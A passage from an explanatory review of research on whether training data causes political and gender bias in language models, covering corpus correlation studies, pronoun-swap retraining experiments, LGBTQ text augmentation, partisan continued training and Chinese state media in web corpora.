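These comparisons also do not show that a model got its lean from its own corpus, because the pretraining corpora are so similar. The average correlation between them is 0.96, and RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. OLMo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.95 with The Pile, so OLMo 3 must correlate at about 0.75 or more with The Pile. It therefore matches The Pile better than Pythia does, even though only Pythia was trained on it.

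This similarity between corpora could explain why models from competing developers lean the same way. If every large collection of English web text has roughly the same political profile, the choice of corpus would make little difference. But the similarity also means that existing corpora don't offer a good comparison. Testing whether a right-leaning corpus produces a right-leaning model requires building such a corpus and training a model on it.

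As in the C4 study, language models supplied all the labels, so the match could be inflated if they share a lean with the models being tested. The researchers checked their classifiers against 200 human-labelled documents from Dolma. The stance classifier did fairly well, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81 out of 1. But the two human annotators agreed only moderately on some policies, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 on restrictive financial policy.

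The count of news outlets described earlier gives some reassurance, since it relies on human ratings of articles and also found more text from the left. In Dolmino 3, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% of the matched documents. However, the count supports only the overall direction of the lean and doesn't check the scores for the eight policies, which the correlations use.

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, which suggests that the lean began in pretraining. But its pretraining and post-training texts also lean the same way, so the correlations can't determine how much each contributed to the assistant's answers.

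### Court cases as a second test

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used more data points and added a rival explanation, that a model's leaning might reflect public opinion, which the corpus only records. The study therefore compared models with both training text and survey answers on 32 cases that the US Supreme Court had decided. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. The Court ruled that they could not, and 77% of surveyed Republicans agreed, compared with 29% of Democrats.

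For each case, the team searched five corpora for keywords, and Llama 3 70B rated each matching document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it). Its ratings of 80 documents correlated with human ratings at 0.68. The team then prompted eight post-trained models for an opinion on each case, 30 times per model.

Only two models in the study, both versions of OLMo, are known to have trained on exactly the corpus tested, Dolma. Their outputs correlated with it at 0.63 and 0.57. These correlations are lower than those in the eight-policy study but more convincing, because they are based on 32 cases. Even a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

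Neither version correlated significantly with the survey respondents. That alone doesn't prove that the models match the corpus better, because the gap between two correlations can arise by chance. The researchers therefore used the Williams test, which compares two correlations that involve the same model and the same cases. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR (another web corpus) significantly more closely than they matched the human groups.

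The result doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. It also rated the documents, so its match with the corpus may partly reflect how it rated them. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't correlate with the corpora linked to it, perhaps because text in other languages influenced its outputs.

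Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem of similar corpora. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, including some that hadn't trained on them and some whose training data is secret. The study is good evidence that these models' answers resemble web text more than they resemble American public opinion, but much weaker evidence that a particular corpus shaped a particular model.

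The two studies also disagree about post-training. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found some of their highest correlations with post-training data. The studies used different models, questions and ways of selecting documents, so either result could depend on the method.

### Gender skew without gendered words

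The simplest way training data could explain gender bias is that models learn which words appear near "he" and which appear near "she". Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* on sentences with no words linked to either gender. If word associations cause the bias, it should disappear from these sentences.

They measured the link with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. For a word *w* and a pronoun *g*,

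PMI(*w*, *g*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *g*) / ( *p*(*w*) × *p*(*g*) ) ]

Here *p*(*w*) and *p*(*g*) are the frequencies of the two words, and *p*(*w*, *g*) is how often they co-occur within ten words of each other. A PMI of zero means they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. A word's gender score is

δ(*w*) = PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he")

A positive score links the word to women and a negative one to men. The researchers calculated the scores from The Pile. They chose 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences that used them with "he" or "she". They then swapped the pronoun to make pairs such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here", and removed every pair containing a word with a strong gender score. They also applied this filter to WinoBias, the pronoun test described earlier, and to Winogender, a similar test.

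A model counted as neutral on a pair if it assigned neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. Removing sentences with gendered words barely raised the share of neutral results. On the shortest new sentences, the strictest filter raised it by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Belem and colleagues conclude that the skew may not be a simple effect of pretraining data. But the data could still explain part of it, because PMI corrects for the overall frequency of each pronoun, and "he" is about 2.4 times as common as "she" in The Pile. If "kettle" appears near "he" 240 times and near "she" 100 times, its gender score is roughly zero. A model that reproduced those proportions would make "he" 2.4 times as likely as "she" near "kettle" and would fail the test. A model could therefore favor male pronouns in supposedly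 neutral sentences because the corpus contains more of them.

A surplus of "he" in the training text would fit the results on the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, where models consistently favoured "he". But it can't explain why OLMo 7B, MPT 30B and Pythia 12B favoured "she" on the shortest of the new sentences, where Llama 2 70B and Mixtral favoured "he".

The Pythia models, which come in several sizes all trained on The Pile, provide the clearest evidence that something besides the corpus matters. On the shortest sentences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was neutral on 12% of pairs and the 12-billion-parameter model on 31%, with no steady trend across sizes.

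Still, the study rules out only the simplest version of the data explanation. The filter checks only the most gendered word in each sentence, so it can miss sentences where several weakly gendered words add up or where a phrase has associations that its separate words lack. The ChatGPT-written sentences may also contain other faint cues. Six people judged about 97% of the sampled sentences neutral, but they may not have noticed patterns that a model can detect.

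### Translating what a speaker says about themselves

Translation tests more directly whether models copy the frequencies of individual words. English "become" does not mark gender, but in Italian a woman says "sono diventata" and a man says "sono diventato". A model that copied its training data word by word would always choose the form that was more common in that data.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, compared training text with the output of models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The models had trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each word's masculine and feminine forms appeared in it. The masculine form made up 68% to 71% of occurrences on average. Yet when the main model produced a feminine form, that form was usually rarer in the training data than its masculine counterpart: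 173 of 197 times in Spanish, 130 of 152 in French and 140 of 152 in Italian.

This is less surprising given that the model had audio of the speaker. When a woman says "I have become", her voice overrides the word counts, and the model got the gender of such terms right for women about 77% to 81% of the time. Chat models similarly use names and pronouns in a prompt as context. A corpus is most informative about a model's output when the prompt provides little other information.

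The researchers also removed the audio, so that the model had to rely on what it had learned about the target language. It then gave the masculine form an average probability of 73% to 81%, depending on the language, which was higher than the masculine share in the training data. A second group of models, trained on the same dataset but with a different design for processing speech, gave the masculine form only 63% to 64%, which was lower than that share. The comparison is imperfect because the first model learned several languages at once and the others learned one each.

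### Women's ages online, in models and in the census

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) compared online images and videos with US census data. The census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women appeared younger than men across about 1.4 million online images and videos. On the film site IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger in their photographs than male celebrities.

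Language models also associate men with older age. The researchers used GPT-2 Large's internal representations to place 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on two scales, one from female to male and one from young to old. Positions on the two scales correlated at 0.87, so categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older people. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

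The team then had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had almost a year less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older men highest but rated young women above young men. Women often scored slightly higher in the hiring tests described earlier, but these results show that the direction of the bias can depend on the applicant's age.

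The study finds the same distortion in web images and in models. This distortion departs from the census, so neither the images nor the models can simply reflect the labour market. But the study doesn't measure training text separately. It treats the models' representations as a summary of internet text, so the correlation of 0.87 is between two associations inside one model and can't show whether the model inherited the association from its corpus or strengthened it.

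Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias, but their baseline is résumés that ChatGPT wrote without a name or gender, not its training data. The 1.6-year gap is smaller than the gaps in the celebrity photographs, though applicants and film stars are hardly comparable.

### Amplification and how a poor comparison can imitate it

Researchers often measure amplification, the extra skew in outputs beyond that in the training data, with a simple formula. For a two-way gender split, it is

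*amplification* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the outputs and *T* the percentage in the training data. Suppose 25% of engineers in the data are women, but only 10% of those in the outputs are. The outputs are 40 points from an even split and the data 25 points, so the amplification is 15 points.

Choosing the right *T* is harder than doing the calculation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied this problem in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on images and captions from the web. The researchers used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations, then compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. At first, the model appeared to amplify gender bias by 12.6 points on average.

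Most of that came from differences between the captions and the prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training images, but for only 30% of the male ones. The prompts never mentioned gender, so a fair comparison uses only captions that don't mention it either.

Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 100 pictures of mechanics, of whom 25 are women. At those rates, about 8 of the women and 52 of the men have captions that don't mention gender, so women are only 13% of the mechanics whose captions resemble the prompt. A model that reproduced this group exactly would generate 13% women. A researcher who compared that with the full 25% would report amplification of 12 percentage points, even though the model had exaggerated nothing.

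When the researchers compared the generated images only with training images whose captions didn't mention gender, average amplification fell from 12.6 to 8.7 points. Choosing captions with wording close to the prompts reduced it to 6.8, and doing both reduced it to 4.4. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7. That figure makes amplification look smaller than it is, because many captions state the gender outright and the model only has to follow them. For captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 2.1.

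So this model mostly reproduced the skew in its data, with perhaps a little amplification. After both corrections, the remaining difference was 1.1 points when the prompt asked for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation and 8.7 points when it asked for "A portrait photo of" them. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain all of it. Stable Diffusion also relies on a separate model to interpret prompts, and that model's training data isn't public.

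The same mistake is easy to make with text. Writers probably specify "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", so a count of every engineer in a corpus would include many who are explicitly labeled as women. A prompt that begins "The engineer said that" resembles the sentences without a gender label. If men are a larger majority in those sentences than in the whole corpus, a model that only copies that majority will seem to amplify the skew in its training data.

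The way software chooses words from a model's probabilities can also create amplification after training. If a model gives "he" a probability of 70%, matching its corpus, software that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time, while software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write it 70% of the time. A study that measures the probabilities directly would find no amplification, even though users of the first kind of software would see a lot of it.

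Researchers are further from a fair comparison for political bias. A stance score of 0.5 for a corpus means three quarters of the documents with a position support a policy. A score of 0.8 for a model means it agreed with short statements very consistently. The difference doesn't measure amplification, because newspaper editorials and questionnaire answers are different kinds of text. A closer equivalent of the caption experiment would give a base model the openings of political articles and compare the side it takes with the side the writers took. The articles would have to be left out of training, since a model can reproduce text it has memorised.

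## Experiments that change gendered text or add text from LGBTQ communities

Few teams can afford to retrain a large model on altered text. Most experiments on gender and sexuality therefore repeat only part of the training, continue training a finished model on new text, or use models small enough to train from scratch.

### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pythia*. When they trained the Pythia models, they saved checkpoints throughout and recorded the order of the training text. For four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they then repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the total) with the same text in the same order, but with every masculine pronoun changed to its feminine counterpart. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training this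 way. Because nothing else differed, any consistent change in bias must come from the pronouns.

On a version of WinoBias that asks the model to choose a pronoun, all four models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often after the swap, and the largest began to favour pronouns that contradict the stereotype. Bias also fell at every model size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. It fell most in the larger models. The swap did little harm to the models' general ability to predict text. However, the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

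The experiment shows that pronouns in the training text affect gender bias, and that changing a small part of training can reverse a stereotype. But the edited text was far from balanced because it contained almost no masculine pronouns. The models may have become more likely to choose "she" for everyone. On a test with equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, that alone would bring the score to an even split but not past it. The largest model's score went past an even split, so it seems to have changed its associations with particular jobs too.

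### Swapping pronouns only near particular jobs

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, using the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, another model whose developers publish its training text and checkpoints.

The researchers first kept only those of the 783 WinoBias sentence pairs where the model correctly identified who the pronoun referred to when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, but got it wrong when the pronoun didn't. They treated jobs stereotyped as male and female separately.

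They then searched one stretch of the training text for documents that mentioned the jobs in those sentences. In documents that mentioned a male-stereotyped job, they changed all the male pronouns to female ones, and they did the reverse for female-stereotyped jobs. They didn't check whether a pronoun referred to the person with the job, so they would have changed both men's pronouns in an article about a mechanic and his brother. They used a grammar parser to choose between forms such as "her" and "hers".

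| Model | Jobs targeted | Biased sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Male-stereotyped | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Female-stereotyped | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Male-stereotyped | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Female-stereotyped | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Finally, they loaded the checkpoint from just before that stretch and trained it on the edited text. They did this three times for each condition, and also repeated the training on the original text. The repeats were necessary because training twice on identical text produced slightly different models, which the researchers attribute to how the work is divided among many chips.

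Repeating the training on the original text also controls for how the researchers chose the sentences. They selected only pairs where the model got the stereotyped sentence right and the other wrong, so the accuracy gap starts at 100 percentage points. Some of those errors probably wouldn't recur in another training run, which would shrink the gap even if the text were unchanged. Comparing the edited runs with the repeated original runs removes this effect.

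Swapping the pronouns narrowed the gap for both models and both groups of jobs but didn't eliminate the bias. The smaller model was more biased to begin with and showed the larger reduction. The results for the larger model are less precise because they rest on only 18 pairs of sentences, so a single changed answer moves its accuracy on the stereotyped or the counter-stereotyped sentences by almost 6 percentage points.

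### Why some bias remained

Changing the co-occurrence of jobs and pronouns reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is a cause of the bias but not the only one. They saw a similar pattern when they tested how the models learn facts. After they removed every document that mentioned, for example, both "Paris" and "France" from the latest stretch of text, the models lost accuracy on those facts but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

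The researchers suggest that the models' remaining knowledge could have come from earlier text, from chains of documents that link the two terms indirectly, or from other words that the models represent in a similar way.

In the gender experiment, the unedited text used earlier in training could account for all of the remaining bias. The smaller model trained for 5,500 steps on ordinary text and then 500 on edited text, and the larger one for 2,000 steps and then 150. By the end of the edited text, more than 90% of each model's training had used the original pronouns. A model that learned its stereotypes entirely from co-occurrence would probably still show some bias after so little training on edited text.

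Belem and colleagues' tests on sentences without gendered words provide better evidence for another cause. OLMo 7B, an older model from the same family, was neutral on only 17.9% of the medium-length pairs.

### Training from scratch on balanced text

Both of these experiments began with models already trained on ordinary text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) instead trained small models from scratch on different versions of a corpus. BabyLMs are trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard, from sources including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. The BabyLM in this study resembles BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words. Training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics chip, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

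Male terms were twice as common as female terms in the original corpus, at 2.07% and 1.03% of the text. To balance it, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contains a gendered term. This made the corpus about 59% larger. They measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two similar tests that cover race and other categories as well as gender.

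The model trained on the augmented corpus was slower to learn some features of language, but with longer training it nearly caught up with the original model. Its bias stayed clearly lower and didn't grow the way the original model's had. The results were similar across four random seeds.

A control experiment tested whether the improvement came from balancing the text or just from adding more of it. The researchers trained another model on a corpus enlarged by the same amount with copies of random sentences. Its bias fell only slightly, so extra text and repetition can't explain most of the improvement.

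The control also rules out the possibility that the gender-swapped copies reduced bias scores mainly by making the model worse at language. Models that are better at language tend to be more biased on these tests, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models, so harming a model's performance could lower its score without correcting any stereotype. But copying random sentences harmed performance as much as the gender-swapped copies did, and it produced only a small part of the reduction in bias.

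The reduction in bias could also have come from the larger share of gendered sentences in the augmented corpus, rather than the more even balance between men and women. If every gendered sentence received one copy, that share rose from about 59% to about 74%, whereas random copying would have left it at about 59%. A control that copied the gendered sentences without switching the genders would separate the two effects, though it's hard to see why more text with the old imbalance would reduce bias.

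Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether removing offensive text reduces bias, a question the larger filtering experiments mostly left open. About 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus were toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced the combined bias score significantly, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences did. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. Offensive text therefore seems to contribute to stereotyping in these small models, but its contribution to gender stereotypes could be smaller, since the score combines several kinds of bias.

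The researchers also used a model to rewrite the corpus with randomly changed references to gender and race. This reduced bias more than simple gender-swapping did, and performance improved slightly. The result broadly matches an earlier, much more expensive experiment on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

### Adding text by and about LGBTQ people

Word swaps are less useful for sexuality than for gender. Changing "gay" to "straight" in an article about a campaign for same-sex marriage would make the article meaningless, so researchers have added new text instead.

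*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tests models with 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The pairs are based on a survey in which 295 LGBTQ adults described stereotypes that had harmed them. For each pair, the test compares the probabilities a model gives to the words the two sentences share. The score is the percentage of pairs in which those words are more probable in the sentence with the LGBTQ identity, so 50 means no preference.

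They also collected two sets of text from January 2015 to September 2022, one of 118,894 American news articles about LGBTQ issues and the other of 4.3 million tweets. Each set had about 4.1 million sentences, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain a difference in results. The researchers then trained separate copies of models such as BERT, GPT-2 and OPT on each set, usually with the same task used in the models' original training.

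Training on either the tweets or the news somewhat reduced the models' anti-LGBTQ bias, and the tweets usually reduced it more. The team later corrected an error in its scoring code, which changed the published scores but not these general findings.

The advantage of tweets was less consistent in an earlier version of the study. Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards WinoQueer*, used smaller sets of text and a simpler test, with sentence pairs such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the straight version.

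| Model | Original | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 73.8 | 57.3 | 55.3 |
| BERT large | 76.3 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| SpanBERT base | 46.0 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| SpanBERT large | 48.4 | 56.3 | 44.0 |

News worked slightly better than tweets for the large version of BERT. The large version of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, showed no preference for straight couples at first but did after training on the news. A score above 50 on this test doesn't necessarily indicate prejudice, because most couples are straight, and a model that matched their frequency would score well above 50. This objection applies less to the stereotypes in the later test.

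Felkner and colleagues argue that tweets work better than news articles because queer people write about themselves with more nuance and compassion than straight journalists do. This is plausible, but the two sets of text differ in more than who wrote them. The researchers found tweets partly by searching for the numbers of anti-trans bills and for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights. The people tweeting therefore probably included many straight supporters, and few LGBTQ people who tweeted about other things. News articles about the same bills presumably quoted people on both sides, so the tweets may have worked better because most of them expressed only one side's views.

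A stronger test of whether authorship matters would compare the same kind of text, expressing similar opinions, written by LGBTQ and straight people. A control set of unrelated tweets would also show how much of the improvement came from informal writing in general.

The added text reduced the models' bias against gay people but not their gender bias. In 2022 the researchers measured how well the models resolved "she" compared with "he", and in most cases the gap became slightly wider. For the large version of SpanBERT, the score for female pronouns was 95% of the score for male pronouns before the extra training, 93% after training on news and 94% after training on tweets.

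### The same text can produce different pronouns

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained on the same text show the same bias. It used pairs of models called Ettin, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same size, training text and general training recipe, but one learned to predict the next token, as chat models do, while the other learned to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. About 70% of the text in the first and longest training stage came from web crawls.

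The researchers gave the models sentences from Winogender, half with male stereotypes and half with female ones, and recorded which pronoun each model chose. Models trained to predict the next token and models trained to fill in hidden words both favoured male pronouns, but the fill-in models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Among the next-token models, larger ones used male pronouns less.

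The shared preference for male pronouns is expected if the bias comes from the training data, given how common "he" is in web text. The difference in neutral pronouns can't come from the text, because both models were trained on the same text, but some of it may come from how they were tested. The researchers had the fill-in models predict a hidden pronoun directly, but for the other models they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. These methods could give different results even for models with similar associations.

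### Does a less biased model stay less biased?

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing bias in a pretrained model also reduces it after the model learns a specific task. They altered RoBERTa in several ways, including removing gender-related information from its word vectors and adding random noise to them. They also tested a version with no pretraining.

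For one task, they trained each version to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The original model was better at recognising male surgeons than female ones, and removing gender information from its word vectors barely changed this. Afterwards, surgeons who used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those who used "she".

The version without pretraining showed almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the original, with a correlation of 0.93, so the biographies alone were enough to produce that pattern. In a statistical analysis, the share of women among the biographies for an occupation explained much more of the final bias than the bias in the pretrained model did.

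The other task was to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Skipping pretraining or adding noise slightly reduced the typical bias against identity terms, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", didn't shrink.

These results don't rule out pretraining as a source of bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of male and female biographies within each occupation, the pretrained model remained almost as biased as before. In general, changing the task data could reduce bias only in models without pretraining. Steed and colleagues note that balancing the numbers doesn't change the sentences in which the words appear. But pretraining may also give a model associations that a modest change to the task data can't remove.

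The results don't rule out web text as a source of bias, because the biographies came from Common Crawl. They show that bias can enter through task data even when that data also comes from the web, like the pretraining corpus. The study altered a model's internal numbers instead of its pretraining text, so it can't show what would have happened if RoBERTa had learned from a balanced corpus.

Jin and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that reducing bias before training a model on a new task made the final model less biased in tests of hate speech detection, toxicity detection and pronoun resolution. The results may differ because the methods did. According to Steed and colleagues, the earlier study reduced bias with an extra round of training, which can change the whole model, while their own treatment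 changed only its word vectors.

### Small models and narrow tests

The largest models in the pronoun experiments have about 7 billion parameters, and the OLMo 2 model of that size had barely begun training. It isn't clear whether larger models respond more strongly to changes in the text. The effect grew with size in Pythia, but in OLMo 2 the smaller model improved more. The OLMo 2 comparison is weak because the smaller model trained on edited text for 500 steps and the larger one for only 150.

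The BabyLM researchers tried to show that their results apply to other models by using several methods to reduce bias in both a BabyLM and BERT. The resulting changes in bias and performance were very similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the results apply to BERT, but BERT is itself a small, old model that can't hold a conversation. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to test on larger models.

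Narrow tests can also make a change look more important than it is. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued BERT's training on between 6,000 and 7,000 news sentences, half of them gender-swapped copies of the other half. Their test used blanks such as "___ dreams of being a full-time engineer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". For each job, they calculated

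*log ratio* = log₂ [ *p*("he") / *p*("she") ]

and averaged it over 51 sentence templates. They then ignored the sign, so that male and female stereotypes wouldn't cancel out, and averaged over 60 jobs. BERT's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. Before the extra training, one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other, and afterwards it was only about 1.06 times as likely.

But the researchers chose training sentences that contained one of the same 60 jobs and a gendered pronoun. The result shows that a small amount of text can almost eliminate a specific association. It doesn't show whether the model also became less biased about jobs that weren't on the list, or about women's abilities and family roles.

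The other gender tests in these experiments also mostly involve choosing a pronoun, interpreting one or comparing two sentences. None of the experiments gave a retrained model résumés to score, and most of the models couldn't have done the task. Balanced text would probably weaken the association between engineers and men in a larger model too. Its effect on hiring scores is much harder to predict. Current chat models often favour women slightly in those scores, despite being trained on male-dominated text.

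## Experiments that add partisan or state-controlled text

In experiments on political bias, researchers continue training a finished model on writing from one side and check whether its answers move towards that side. They add text instead of editing it because no edit turns a left-wing editorial into an equally good right-wing one as simply as swapping pronouns turns a sentence about a man into one about a woman.

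### Left-wing and right-wing text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six collections of similar size, three of news from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets and three of posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They removed hateful text so that they could test the effect of partisan writing without it. They then continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa on each collection.

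They measured the models' politics with the Political Compass Test, whose economic and social scores each run from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa fills in blanks, so the researchers gave it each of the test's 62 statements followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a short response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed with the statement.

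The scores generally moved in the direction of the added text. In the largest shift, left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, didn't push the model to the extremes. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually moved the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

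Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table shows how well four of them detected hate speech against different groups, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Added text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
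| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The models given left-wing text were one to two points better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also report that right-wing text helped models detect hate speech against dominant groups, but less consistently. The model given right-wing Reddit posts did best on hate speech against white people and worst on hate speech against men.

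In misinformation detection, models trained on added left-wing text were more likely to flag false claims from right-wing outlets and less likely to flag those from outlets like CNN. Models trained on added right-wing text showed the reverse pattern. Right-wing text also made detection slightly worse overall. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true and on false items) fell from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 86.0% after training on right-wing Reddit posts.

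This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Both models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards, and neither can hold a conversation. But most later experiments have followed its design and share its main limitation, which is that they add the partisan text after ordinary pretraining.

### What held up in later work

Later studies confirmed that slanted text can shift the political positions of larger models, though they mostly used example answers rather than web text. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on politically slanted example answers. A small number of examples shifted the models' positions, including on topics the examples didn't cover. *PoliTune* (2024) used right-leaning example answers to move Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the right on the Political Compass.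 Both studies tested post-training, so they provide little evidence about the effects of web text in pretraining.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), however, casts doubt on using that test to measure the effect of political training text. The researchers trained four small chat models on eight datasets, four political and four with no political content, which gave 16 comparisons for each kind of text. The social score changed significantly in 15 of the 16 comparisons after neutral text and in 13 after political text. The economic score changed in 11 of 16 after each kind of text.

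So a shift on this test doesn't by itself show that a model has picked up political views. Kamal and colleagues checked whether scores moved, not whether they moved in the direction of the text, and they chose datasets that were political but not necessarily one-sided. Their result therefore doesn't overturn Feng and colleagues' finding that scores generally moved in the direction of the text, but it does make the many shifts of about half a point hard to trust.

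A newer experiment, reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), has a better control. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3 on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose political content is to the right of Wikipedia's. Both sets contained versions of the same 52,304 articles, so neither the extra training itself nor a difference in subject matter can explain a difference between the copies.

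The researchers then had each copy debate simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values, and recorded how often it accepted the user's argument. After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Grokipedia may differ from Wikipedia in style as well as politics, and language models scored the debates, but the results are good evidence that training on ordinary encyclopedia prose can remove a left lean from a fairly capable model.

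### Chinese state media in training data

All of these researchers chose the text they added, whereas Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, began with text that was already in the training data. Their *Nature* paper uses six studies, five of them about China, to argue that governments that control the media shape what appears online, that developers train models on it, and that the models' answers come to favour those governments. Only the third study tests the effect of text directly, by changing a model's training text.

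The first study is an audit. The team had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. It calls both sets "state-coordinated". It compared them with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, by measuring how many five-word sequences two documents share. If each has 100 different sequences and they have 20 in common, then

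*similarity* = 20 / √(100 × 100) = 0.2

which was the threshold for a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. They judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying, either from each other or from a shared source.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The share was between 3.3% and 24.0%, depending on the keyword, for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather.

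The paper's most quoted comparison is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in CulturaX as Chinese Wikipedia. The arithmetic is right, but the team counted state-coordinated wording wherever it appeared and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site, which supplied 0.0402% of the documents. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is the fairer figure and still a large imbalance.

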